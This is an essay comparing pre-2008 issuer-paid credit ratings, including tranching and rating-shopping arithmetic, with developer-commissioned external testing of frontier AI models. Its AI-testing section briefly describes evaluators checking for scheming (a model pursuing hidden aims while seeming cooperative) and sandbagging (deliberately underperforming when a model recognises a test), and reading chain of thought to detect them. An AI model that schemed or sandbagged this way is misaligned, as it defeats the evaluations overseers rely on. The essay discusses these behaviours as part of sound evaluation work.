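# Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings Before 2008 as an Analogy for Developer-Commissioned AI Testing

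## What an issuer-paid rating and a developer-commissioned AI test are

A credit rating agency publishes letter grades for how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Since the early 1970s, the big American agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) have made most of their money from the borrowers they grade, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave AAA, the highest grade, to many securities built from home loans, and many of those grades proved badly wrong.

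AI developers have begun to bring in outside organisations to test new models for dangerous abilities, usually before the public can use them. The developer generally chooses the organisation, often offers to pay it, and has a say in what it tests and what it may publish. Some people in AI policy think this repeats the arrangement between credit rating agencies and the issuers that paid them. Whether they are right depends on the details of both arrangements.

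### Bonds, ratings and the people who used them

A bond is a loan that a borrower takes from many investors at once. The borrower, or issuer, may be a company, a city or a national government, and it promises to pay interest during the loan and return the original sum at the end. Anyone who buys a bond is therefore a lender, and the economist White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, starts from every lender's question of whether the money will be repaid. A bank can study the books of a firm it lends to, but a small insurer holding bonds from two hundred issuers cannot do that for each of them at a sensible cost. An individual saver is even less able to, so both turn to a third party.

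*The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bulletin for ordinary investors, defines a rating as an assessment of an entity's ability to pay its financial obligations. The usual scale runs from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and those rated lower are speculative, or "junk". Standard & Poor's (S&P) reserves AAA for issuers with an "extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments".

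An agency rating a bond does not consider whether the price is fair or whether the holder could sell it quickly. A rating is not a guarantee, and the SEC reminds investors that AAA bonds sometimes default. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) presents the grades as a ranking rather than as fixed probabilities of default, so an AA bond is one the agency thinks less likely to default than a BBB bond. S&P grades the chance that the lender will lose something, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much. According to the SEC, there is no agreed way to measure how accurate ratings are, which makes it harder to determine whether an agency was too generous.

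The issuer asks for a rating, analysts meet its managers and study its finances, and a committee votes. The agency then tells the issuer the result, publishes it and monitors the bond. *Two Thumbs Down for the Credit Rating Agencies* (Partnoy 1999) describes this process at S&P in the 1990s. The analyst's work took about three weeks, a committee of up to ten people met in secret, and an unhappy issuer could appeal. By S&P's own count, about one issuer in twenty appealed, and a quarter of those won.

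Mutual funds, pension funds, banks and insurers used ratings to supplement their own analysis and to limit what their managers could buy. In the 1930s, according to Partnoy, the large New York banks used ratings to check their own findings, while small country banks depended on them almost entirely. Issuers cared about ratings because a better grade usually means a lower interest rate. From 1936, federal rules barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade, which gave the agencies' opinions new legal force.

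A mortgage-backed security is a bond repaid from the payments on a pool of home loans. White dates the first modern one to 1970, when Ginnie Mae, a US government agency, issued it. Buyers could not investigate the thousands of households that might be in a pool, so Ginnie Mae guaranteed that investors would get their money even if homeowners stopped paying. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies with government backing, followed with their own guarantees. These three issued almost all such securities until the late 1990s, when private issuers entered the business on a large scale. Private issuers divided each deal into tranches, with the lowest taking losses first so that the top one could receive an AAA rating.

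The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the agencies later downgraded many of these securities, often to below investment grade, while their ratings of corporate bonds reportedly did not have the same problems. Critics blame the issuer-pays model. Defenders answer that the agencies had expected house prices to hold up, as had many respected observers who earned no rating fees.

### How the agencies came to charge the issuer

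John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a book on American railroads that he sold to investors. Others on Wall Street thought this foolish. Partnoy recounts that one told Moody to trade on the information instead of selling it for the price of a book. Poor's Publishing Company began rating in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard Statistics merged in 1941 to become Standard & Poor's. All of these firms earned their money from subscribers.

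Issuers disliked ratings at first. They sometimes protested low grades, and some companies let an agency know that they "could do something" for it if a grade went up. Agencies therefore had a temptation to favor issuers even before issuers paid for ratings.

Few companies defaulted in the 1940s and 1950s, and investors had little reason to buy credit research. Even in the 1960s each agency had only a few analysts and earned its revenue mainly from selling published reports. The agencies then switched to charging issuers in stages. In 1968 S&P decided to charge cities and other municipal issuers for their ratings. When a *New York Times* reporter asked an S&P vice president, Brenton Harries, whether this might create a conflict of interest, he said it would not. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*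 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). Fitch made the move in the same period. By the 1990s, Partnoy reports, issuers supplied 95 percent of the agencies' revenue, at a typical price of two or three hundredths of a percent of the sum borrowed, or $20,000 to $30,000 on a $100 million bond.

White remarks that nobody has thoroughly explored why they switched, but the literature offers a few likely explanations.

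The best-known explanation for why agencies began charging issuers is the photocopier. A rating is only a few letters long, so an agency can hardly stop its subscribers from sharing it with people who haven't paid. Economists call this free-riding. It had always been possible, but fast, cheap copying spread in the late 1960s, and the agencies may well have feared that a dozen firms would share one subscriber's manual. Charging the issuer removes the problem because the agency collects its fee once and can then give the rating away.

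Free-riding explains why the agencies wanted a new source of money, but not why issuers agreed to pay. White argues that sound borrowers gain when someone credible tells lenders that they are sound, and that banks and insurers subject to ratings-based rules could not readily buy a bond without a suitable grade. The weak point of this explanation is timing, since the bank rule dated from 1936 and the agencies went on charging investors for another thirty years. White suggests only that the spread of such rules may have made the agencies realize that issuers needed ratings and would pay for them.

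The third explanation is the 1970 default of Penn Central, a railroad company that failed to repay $82 million of commercial paper, which is short-term corporate debt. Investors began to ask for more sophisticated credit research, which the agencies, according to Partnoy, were too small to supply. The default would also have made issuers more willing to pay for proof that they were creditworthy. It may have made it easier to charge corporate issuers, but it cannot have started the change, because S&P had begun charging municipal issuers two years earlier.

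Bush adds in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that issuer-pays gave agencies access to private information from the companies they rated, whereas before 1970 they had relied on public information. This claim seems the weakest of the four, because Partnoy describes issuers in the 1920s giving agencies non-public information to argue for better ratings, though he also finds that much of what the agencies used in the 1930s was ordinary investment news.

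Under the new model, an issuer unhappy with one agency could threaten to take its business to another. White notes that an agency could also pressure an issuer by hinting that it would publish an unflattering, unsolicited rating unless the issuer became a customer. Charging investors instead would not remove every conflict of interest. An investor who already holds a bond would like its rating to stay high, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply might prefer a low rating.

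The risk that an agency would give in to an issuer long seemed theoretical. White finds no noticeable case of it in the 1980s or 1990s, and the agencies had a reputation for toughness. Opinion had changed by October 2007, when Adam Lashinsky of Fortune wrote that the agencies' fees depended on the bonds being sold. He also reported that people in the debt business, when asked about the conflict, said it had always worked this way, although the arrangement was about thirty-seven years old.

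### What happens when a developer commissions a test

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release. Several also give access to an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's case that it is safe. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT does this. OpenAI has supported such testing since it launched GPT-4, and defines its purpose as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards.

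The evaluator usually signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets secure access to an early version of the model. For some work OpenAI supplies a version with fewer safeguards, or a "helpful-only" version that will answer any request, however harmful, so that the evaluator can learn what the model can do once someone has got past its refusals. The evaluator runs its own tests and reports back to OpenAI. OpenAI then usually puts a summary in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The evaluator may publish a longer account once OpenAI has reviewed it. The result may be a score, a set of observations or a few paragraphs of judgement, rather than anything like a letter grade.

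Evaluators mostly look for four kinds of danger, including hacking and help with weapons, above all biological ones. For biological weapons, the nonprofit SecureBio has a test of practical virology knowledge, and OpenAI also had a panel of specialists try their own scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. For hacking, cybersecurity evaluators tried the model both with and without its safeguards.

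They also test for autonomous action, which is how much a model can do without a person steering it. The research organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled human would need, that the model can complete at a given success rate. A related worry is that a model might speed up the building of its successors. They also test for deception, including scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Deception is hard to test for because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. For that reason OpenAI let several evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers.

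Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's tests without running any of their own. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, its staff retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. They sent recommendations over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

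A commissioned test is an outside assessment in which the developer decides who does it, who funds it or what it covers. A test can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and some decline, but OpenAI still invited them.

### Five questions to ask of both

Critics of the rating agencies disagree about what went wrong. In *Ratings Reform*, the law professor Coffee (2011) divides them into two camps. One blames the conflict of interest created by letting issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The other blames regulators, who required investors to use ratings and so gave the agencies a captive market. Coffee sides mostly with the first camp. Five questions about AI testing cover both the contract between developer and evaluator, which corresponds to the first diagnosis, and any use the law makes of the evaluator's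 verdict, which corresponds to the second.

1. Who chooses the assessor? A bond issuer could pick its agency and pick a different one next time. Coffee treats this as separable from payment: an independent body could select the agency and the issuer could still foot the bill.

2. Who pays, and on what condition? Payment can take the form of cash or of free use of the model. It can also depend on something, as the fees Lashinsky described depended on a sale. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on an assessment's results.

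3. Who sets the scope? A rating covers credit risk and nothing else. In an AI test somebody has to decide which version of the model the evaluator sees, which dangers it looks for, and whether it runs experiments or reads the developer's.

4. Who controls publication? Issuer-pays made ratings free to everyone, but in the 1990s S&P still undertook not to publish a rating the issuer did not want, while Moody's insisted on its right to publish regardless. OpenAI reviews and approves what its evaluators publish.

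5. What legal weight does the verdict carry? An opinion that investors may ignore is a different thing from one that decides what a bank may buy.

The last question is now before the US Congress, where members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill requires independent audits. The bill would also license competing private verifiers, a plan welcomed by Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for the idea. OpenAI has since backed mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification.

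## Two models: building AAA bonds from risky loans, and shopping for a rating

Mortgage ratings could go wrong in two ways. An agency might make an honest mistake that the design of the bonds magnified, or a bank might try different agencies until it found one whose mistake favored it. Simple arithmetic shows how each works. Neither requires anyone to lie, so an inaccurate rating alone is weak evidence that an issuer's money bought it.

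### From risky loans to an AAA bond

Suppose a pool holds $100 million of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. If 10 percent of the loans default and the lender loses 40 percent of each defaulted loan after repossessing and selling the house, the pool loses 10% × 40% = 4 percent, or $4 million. Someone who owned an ordinary share of the pool would also lose 4 percent, which is too much for an AAA rating.

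Now suppose the bank divides the claims on the pool into a bottom tranche of $20 million and an AAA tranche of $80 million. The first $20 million of losses falls on the bottom tranche, so the AAA tranche has a loss cushion of 20 percent. When the pool loses $4 million, the AAA holders lose nothing. They would lose money only if more than half of the loans defaulted (50% × 40% = 20%), five times the expected number. The loans are as risky as before, but the bank has moved the expected loss onto the holders of the bottom tranche, who want a higher interest rate in return.

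*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the idea with two bonds. Each promises $1 and has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing. The bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim pays unless both fail. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time (10% × 10%), a tenth as often as either bond, and the junior claim fails 19 percent of the time. With three such bonds and three claims, the top claim fails 0.1 percent of the time, the middle one 2.8 percent and the bottom one 27.1 percent. Two-thirds of the money is then in claims that are safer than the original bonds.

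This result depends on the two bonds defaulting independently. If they always default together, the senior claim fails 10 percent of the time, as often as each bond, and tranching achieves nothing. Correlation changes how the expected loss on the pool is divided among the tranches, but not its size.

Agencies had little practice at estimating this, because an analyst rating one company's bonds can ignore whether that company would fail at the same time as others. Rating a tranche requires estimating how the whole pool behaves together. The rating scale also leaves little room for error. In the Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues use, the ten investment-grade ratings cover annual default rates of 0.02 to 0.75 percent. By Fitch's count, about 60 percent of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues.

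### A deal made out of other deals

Banks could get still more AAA bonds out of the same loans by pooling the lower tranches of earlier deals and slicing them again. A deal of this kind is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

Suppose a bank takes from each of many mortgage deals the tranche that absorbs losses between 5 and 10 percent of its pool. A pool loss of 4 percent leaves that tranche whole, a loss of 7 percent takes 40 percent of its value (two of its five points), and a loss of 10 percent takes everything. The bank pools these tranches into a CDO and gives the CDO's AAA slice a cushion of 30 percent. The slice starts to lose money once the tranches have lost 30 percent of their value, which happens when pool losses reach 5 + (0.3 × 5) = 6.5 percent. The 20 percent cushion in the mortgage deal is smaller, but it covers pool losses of up to 20 percent.

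The table assumes that every mortgage pool suffers the same loss and that each default still costs 40 percent of the loan.

| Loans that default | Loss on each mortgage pool | Loss on the 5-to-10 percent tranches | Loss on the CDO's AAA slice | Loss on the mortgage deals' own AAA tranches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16.25% | 6.5% | 30% | 0 (losses begin here) | 0 |
| 17.5% | 7% | 40% | 14% | 0 |
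| 20% | 8% | 60% | 43% | 0 |
| 25% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If twice as many borrowers default as the agency expected, holders of the CDO's AAA slice lose 43 percent of their money, while holders of the AAA tranches in the original deals lose nothing. Errors in the default rate and in the loss per default also multiply. If defaults double to 20 percent and the loss on each rises from 40 to 50 percent, pool losses reach 10 percent and the slice is worthless.

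A thicker cushion in the CDO adds little protection against bad mortgages. Raising it from 30 to 50 percent means the slice begins to lose money at a pool loss of 7.5 percent instead of 6.5. A tranche goes from intact to worthless over only five points of pool loss, so each extra ten points of cushion add half a point of protection.

The AAA grade is justified only if the pools are unlikely to all go bad together. Suppose a CDO holds equal tranches from 100 pools, and each tranche has a 10 percent chance of being worthless and otherwise pays in full. If the pools are independent, about ten tranches fail, and the AAA slice loses money only if more than thirty do. The chance of that is less than one in ten million. If the pools all fail or all pay together, the chance is 10 percent. An agency that rates every tranche correctly but wrongly assumes the pools are independent can therefore underestimate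 the AAA slice's risk by a factor of more than a million.

Spreading loans across regions could have provided some of this independence, since a factory closure in Ohio doesn't affect house prices in Arizona, but a national fall in prices affects every pool. Coval and colleagues add that many pools held loans from similar places and years, and that large-scale subprime lending was too new to have much history to study. Building deals from other deals also became common. According to Moody's, the share of CDOs (by value) that held other structured assets rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

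Their simulation shows the same fragility with more realistic machinery. They created 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each, and gave every bond a 5 percent chance of default over five years and a recovery of half its face value. From each CDO they took the middle tranche, which absorbed losses between 6 and 12 percent, and they pooled the forty middle tranches into a new deal with the same cut points. The middle tranche of that second deal earned an AAA. Then they changed the assumptions:

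- With a default probability of 7.5 percent instead of 5, the original bonds would slip only within the BB range, but the AAA tranche dropped to the BBB range.
- With 10 percent, it lost half of its expected payoff and fell off the bottom of the rating scale.
- With the default probability back at 5 percent but the default correlation inside each pool at 60 percent instead of 20, its expected payoff fell by a quarter.

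The senior tranches of the original forty CDOs were far less affected. Doubling the default probability reduced their expected payoff by 0.01 percent, although their rating still fell from AAA to the A range. Coval and colleagues chose numbers that broadly resemble the market rather than any particular deal, and they assumed that defaults in different pools were independent. Their model therefore leaves out the risk of all the pools failing together, yet the second deal still collapsed.

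At least one agency's assumptions were much more optimistic than these stress cases. In March 2007, staff at First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch what drove its subprime model. Fitch cited borrowers' credit scores and house prices that kept rising at low or mid single-digit rates, as they had for fifty years. Fitch's staff said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period, and that the damage might reach as high as the AA or AAA tranches.

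Even a perfectly accurate grade would not have shown under what circumstances an investor was likely to lose money. A large pool averages out borrowers' individual misfortunes, such as illness or divorce, but not the risk of a general slump. Senior tranches therefore fail mostly in the worst economic conditions, when the investor's other assets are also losing value. Coval and colleagues compare these tranches to catastrophe bonds for the economy and argue that buyers should have demanded much higher interest on them than on corporate bonds with the same grade.

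They don't put most of the blame on the agencies, because bank regulators and professional investors missed the same problem. They recommend that agencies treat their own estimates as uncertain, which would mean far fewer AAA bonds. But the innocent explanation seems incomplete, because an agency that took this advice would have shrunk its own fastest-growing business. An agency that earned its fees deal by deal had little reason to look for the error.

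### Three honest raters and one issuer

An issuer can shop for ratings only if it learns the likely grade before committing. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, describe the fee that made this possible. The issuer paid for an assessment and paid again if it wanted the agency to publish the result. An issuer that disliked the result could keep the grade private and try another agency.

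Suppose an AAA tranche truly needs a loss cushion of 20 percent. Three agencies estimate the figure honestly. Each is right on average but makes its own random error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of their estimates fall between 16 and 24 percent. The bank needs one rating and hires whichever agency asks for the smallest cushion.

If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of three estimates lies on average 0.846 standard deviations below the truth. The published cushion therefore averages 20 − (0.846 × 4) = 16.6 percent. On a $100 million pool, the bank sells an average of $83.4 million of AAA bonds when the loans support only $80 million. The cushion is adequate only when all three agencies err on the cautious side, so it is too thin in seven deals out of eight. If the loans are harder to judge and the standard deviation doubles to 8 points,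 the average cushion drops to 13.2 percent. In both cases the bias comes entirely from the bank's choice of the lowest estimate, since no agency has shaded its opinion.

The result changes if investors or regulators require two ratings. The bank then drops the strictest of the three agencies and hires the other two. Its tranche has to satisfy both, so the stricter of the two sets the cushion, and that agency's estimate is the middle one of the three. The middle of three honest estimates is as likely to be too high as too low, and it averages 20 percent however noisy the estimates are.

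| Agencies the bank consults | Ratings it needs | Estimate that sets the cushion | Average cushion, error of 4 points | Average cushion, error of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the only one | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | the lower | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 1 | the lowest | 16.6% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 2 | the middle | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | the highest | 23.4% | 26.8% |

This matters because mortgage deals rarely had a single rating. The economists Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro cite a sample in which only 1 percent did. Shopping among honest, independent raters is therefore a poor explanation for inflated grades, and there must be another cause.

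One possibility is that the agencies lower their estimates to win business. Under a two-rating rule, the strictest agency on each deal earns no publication fee, so three honest agencies each lose a third of the deals. If one takes 2 points off its estimates while its rivals stay honest, its share of the deals rises from 67 percent to about 79 percent. Its rivals can win the business back by doing the same. Once all three have done so, each is back at 67 percent and the average cushion is 18 percent.

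The raters may instead share their errors. If all three assume that house prices never fall, and each therefore sets the cushion 5 points too low, the middle estimate averages 15 percent. Requiring more ratings does not correct a mistake that every rater makes.

Shopping and tranching can also compound each other, more so when the bank shops for the ratings on the mortgage tranches than for the CDO's own AAA rating. If shopping for the CDO's rating reduces the required cushion from 30 percent to 26.6, the AAA slice begins to lose at a pool loss of 6.3 percent instead of 6.5, which is hardly any difference. If shopping instead takes one point off the cushion beneath the mortgage tranches, so that they absorb pool losses between 4 and 9 percent, the CDO's AAA slice begins to lose at 5.5 percent, even with its own cushion still at 30.

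### Why the bias might have appeared only in the 2000s

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s and could presumably have shopped from the start, yet for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) proposed that shopping became more worthwhile as assets grew more complex. The agencies in their theory are honest, as in the arithmetic above. The agencies' forecasts nearly agree on a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by asking around, but they differ more on a complicated one, which makes the most favourable forecast worth finding. With an error of 1 point, the lowest of three estimates is on average 0.8 points too low, and with an error of 8 points it is 6.8 points too low.

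An investor who knows that a bank picked the lowest of three estimates can add 3.4 points back to the cushion and pay accordingly. Shopping is therefore profitable only if some buyers do not make this correction, either because they are naive or because the rules they follow refer only to the grade. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that such buyers exist, as do most theorists who have written on shopping.

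### What happens when agencies can lie

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) centres on such buyers and also allows the agencies to be dishonest. In its model, a bond is equally likely to be good, in which case it never defaults, or bad, in which case it defaults with probability *p*. An agency receives a private signal about the bond that is correct with probability *e*. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while the rest are trusting and take a published rating at face value. The trusting investors are meant to represent people such as pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how their bonds perform.

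The agency posts its fee, sees its signal and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and it never wants a bad one, so an agency that reports bad news earns nothing. An agency that calls a bad bond good collects the fee but takes a risk. If the bond defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on, which costs it future profits worth *R*. The chance of this, given a bad signal, is *e* × *p*. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever

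fee > *e* × *p* × *R*.

In an invented example, the agency's signal is right 90 percent of the time, a bad bond defaults 20 percent of the time, and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. A lie then costs the agency $1.8 million on average, so an agency that can charge $1 million for a good grade will tell the truth. If a boom cuts the default rate of bad bonds to 5 percent, the expected cost of a lie falls to $450,000, and the same agency will inflate the grade. A boom may also bring in more trusting investors and so raise the price an issuer will pay for a good grade. Better rating models make a good grade more valuable to sell, but they also make investors more likely to catch a lie.

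Bolton and colleagues' most surprising result is that two honest agencies are worse than one, even though investors could compare their views. With one honest agency, the most an issuer can do is hide a bad rating. If there are two and they disagree, the issuer can publish the good rating and hide the bad one, and trusting investors will take the good rating at face value. If the agencies are dishonest, two are no better than one, and investors as a group would be better off with no agency at all.

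The exception is that two honest agencies do better than one dishonest one, but this combination arises only under narrow conditions. Trusting investors must be scarce, and a second opinion must add little to the first. The exception disappears in a two-period version, in which an agency's reputation is worth the profits it expects in the second period. The same condition then determines whether agencies lie in the first period, however many of them there are, and the monopoly always does better. This result depends a good deal on the assumptions that there is a minimum share of trusting investors and that those investors never ask why they see only one agency's rating.

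The model implies that requiring every issuer to buy both agencies' ratings would end shopping and inflation. Issuers could not hide a rating, and an agency's fee would no longer depend on what it reports. Under the two-out-of-three rule, an issuer can still leave one agency out, so agencies are still tempted to inflate ratings to avoid being dropped. Bolton and colleagues say that in practice the requirement would mean buying ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

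Payment in advance is a weaker remedy. It removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but still lets the issuer hide a rating it dislikes, so the paper also recommends compulsory disclosure. An agency paid in advance may also neglect careful work if that work is expensive, so the paper recommends some oversight of rating methods. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) focuses on this second problem. In its model, nobody can observe how hard the agency works, and the best way to pay it depends on whether the firm, its investors or a public planner orders the rating.

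Bolton and colleagues disagree sharply with the view that tranching lets banks make safe bonds out of risky ones. In their model, an issuer that learns its bond is bad adds just enough protection to the senior tranche to qualify for the good grade. They conclude that this benefits only the seller and the agency, and exists to make trusting investors comfortable. The conclusion follows fairly directly from their assumptions, since every investor in this part of the model is trusting and none has a real need for safe assets. Coval and colleagues, by contrast, show that the protection under a first-round senior tranche was real. The 2010 abstract by Bolton and colleagues listed tranching as a third distortion, but the abstract of the 2012 journal version lists only two.

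### When a good name stops being a restraint

The agencies usually replied that inflating ratings would ruin their business, because nobody would buy ratings from a firm known to inflate them. Others found this persuasive, including a committee of central bankers that examined structured finance in 2005 and concluded that its conflicts of interest were unlikely to be materially worse than those for ordinary bonds.

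Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested the argument in a formal model and found that reputation restrains an agency only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and when its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. An agency builds its reputation with accurate ratings, and the better that reputation is, the more the agency can earn from an inflated one. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which the agency builds trust and then exploits it.

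By 2006 Moody's income had moved in the dangerous direction, with 44 percent of its revenue coming from structured products and 32 percent from corporate bonds, its traditional business. These figures do not prove that Moody's had passed the tipping point, which depends on how much its reputation was worth and how quickly investors would have noticed a decline in standards. The model also has only one agency, so it cannot show whether a rival would have helped.

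Raters can face the same temptation even when sellers do not pay for their ratings. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models an online marketplace that rates its own sellers and earns a commission on each sale. Better ratings mean more sales, so the marketplace has a reason to inflate them. In both settings, the temptation arises because the rater earns more when the deal goes through.

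Jeon and Lovo contrast the reputation view with a rival one, in which an agency can keep selling ratings that regulations require even after it loses its reputation.

### What the data should show

These theories lead to different expectations about the same set of bonds, and economists have since checked many of them against the record.

| If the cause was... | ...then the data should show |
|---|---|
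| honest errors that tranching magnified | the worst failures in CDOs made from other deals; similar mistakes at every agency; no advantage for favoured issuers |
| shopping among honest raters | more inflation on loans that are hard to judge; worse performance by bonds with fewer ratings; investors who pay no less for a bond with a lone rating |
| agencies that bent to win fees | better grades for large and repeat issuers; higher grades when a new competitor gains ground, even where issuers cannot shop |
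| agencies that spent their reputations | standards that fall as complex products take over the agency's income, with the most trusted agencies among the offenders |

Nearly every theory predicts that rating standards would decline during the boom, so a decline alone is weak evidence for any of them. Loans were getting harder to judge, defaults were rare, fees were rising, and the models' assumption about house prices had not yet failed. Comparing large and small issuers is a better test. An honest agency that misjudged the housing market should misjudge it equally for both, so a consistent advantage for large issuers would suggest that fees influenced the ratings.

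Corporate bonds provide another test of whether shopping explains higher ratings. Moody's and S&P rated practically every rated corporate bond, so issuers had little opportunity to choose between them. If the two agencies' ratings still rose as Fitch gained market share, shopping could not be the reason. It would be more likely that the agencies had relaxed their standards to keep customers.

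## What investigators found inside the rating agencies

Three official US inquiries examined the rating agencies' own files between 2007 and 2011. The files were better evidence of why ratings were wrong than the bonds themselves, which look much the same whether a rating came from an honest mistake or a wish to please the bank.

The SEC, which Congress had given authority over rating agencies in 2006, was the first to investigate. In August 2007, weeks after the first mass downgrades, its staff began examining how Moody's, S&P and Fitch had rated subprime mortgage securities and the CDOs built on them. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said in his *Statement at News Conference Announcing Release of Examination Report* (2008) that about 40 staff members had worked on the examinations, which covered hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records and email. The SEC's *Summary Report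 of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008), published in July 2008, presented the staff's findings, generally without naming the agency each one concerned.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can subpoena documents, spent two years investigating the wider financial crisis under Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican. It held more than 150 interviews and depositions and collected tens of millions of pages. It used Moody's and S&P as its case studies on ratings, and current and former employees of both firms testified on 23 April 2010. The subcommittee published that hearing as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) and released a 635-page report in April 2011.

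Congress created the third inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in May 2009. It had six Democratic and four Republican members (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2011), and all four Republicans dissented from its final report of January 2011. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, held 19 days of public hearings and used Moody's as its case study. Investigators therefore know most about Moody's and least about Fitch, which only the SEC examined closely.

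### How many AAA grades, and how many lasted

The Commission counted nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities that Moody's rated AAA between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private-sector American companies held that rating. At a hearing in June 2010, the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, gave a figure of 42,625 residential mortgage-backed securities for the same years. The two figures are compatible because "mortgage-related" is a broader term that can include bonds backed by loans on offices and shops, and CDOs made from mortgage bonds. These would presumably account for the difference of about 2,000.

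Both figures count tranches, not deals, and a single pool can yield several AAA tranches. One Goldman Sachs deal described in the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) had five. Levin also said that Moody's rated about 10,000 residential mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 combined, while Angelides counted 9,029 AAA grades from Moody's on mortgage securities in 2006 alone. These numbers are hard to reconcile, so the two men were probably counting different units.

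The downgrade figures also measure different things:

| Securities | What happened to them | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006, worth $869 billion | Moody's later lowered the grade by any amount | 83% |
| AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 | below investment grade by February 2010 | 93% |
| AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2007 | below investment grade by February 2010 | 91% |
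| Option ARM securities issued in 2006 and 2007 (loans whose balance could grow if the borrower paid the minimum) | below investment grade by February 2010 | 97% |

The 83 percent comes from the Commission and the rest from Levin. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), the press release for the subcommittee's final report, states that over 90 percent of the AAA ratings given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk. That looks too broad. A security cannot reach junk without a downgrade, so if 83 percent of Moody's 2006 ratings were downgraded, 90 percent of them cannot have fallen to junk. The higher figure seems to apply to the riskier loans.

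A downgrade also differs from a loss, because it means only that the agency has changed its opinion, while the holder loses money only when the pool's losses exceed the cushion. Suppose an AAA tranche has a loss cushion of 20 percent and the agency raises its forecast of pool losses from 4 percent to 15. The tranche will lose nothing if the new forecast is right, but a margin of five points is too small for an AAA, so the agency cuts the rating. The Commission staff's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* distinguishes the two in an appendix on "downgrades and impairments" of CDOs, where an impairment is roughly a bond that has missed payments or is almost certain to. Economists later measured the losses themselves and found that those on mortgage securities were far smaller than the downgrades might suggest.

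Holders who had to sell, or whose rules required a high grade, still lost money as soon as a security was downgraded. Levin considered the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 the immediate trigger of the crisis.

### Criteria, models and the fear of losing a deal

An agency's criteria are its general rules, such as how much protection against losses an AAA tranche needs for a given type of loan. Loosening a criterion raises the ratings on every later deal of that type, even if analysts apply the rules correctly.

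In August 2004 an S&P manager emailed colleagues about a meeting that week to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". The manager added that losing the CDOs would mean losing the underlying business too. The email is one of the most direct exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, because it connects the criteria to the fear of losing business in one sentence. Managers at Moody's also tracked market share. Brian Clarkson, who later became the company's president, reported in 2003 that the CDO team had a 96 percent share against a target of 95 percent. The share in commercial mortgage securities had dropped from 84 to 75 percent, mainly because competitors had eased their standards. The subcommittee observes that Clarkson did not discuss accuracy in his review.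 The 75 percent share matched the team's target, which suggests that Moody's was still prepared to give up some business in 2003.

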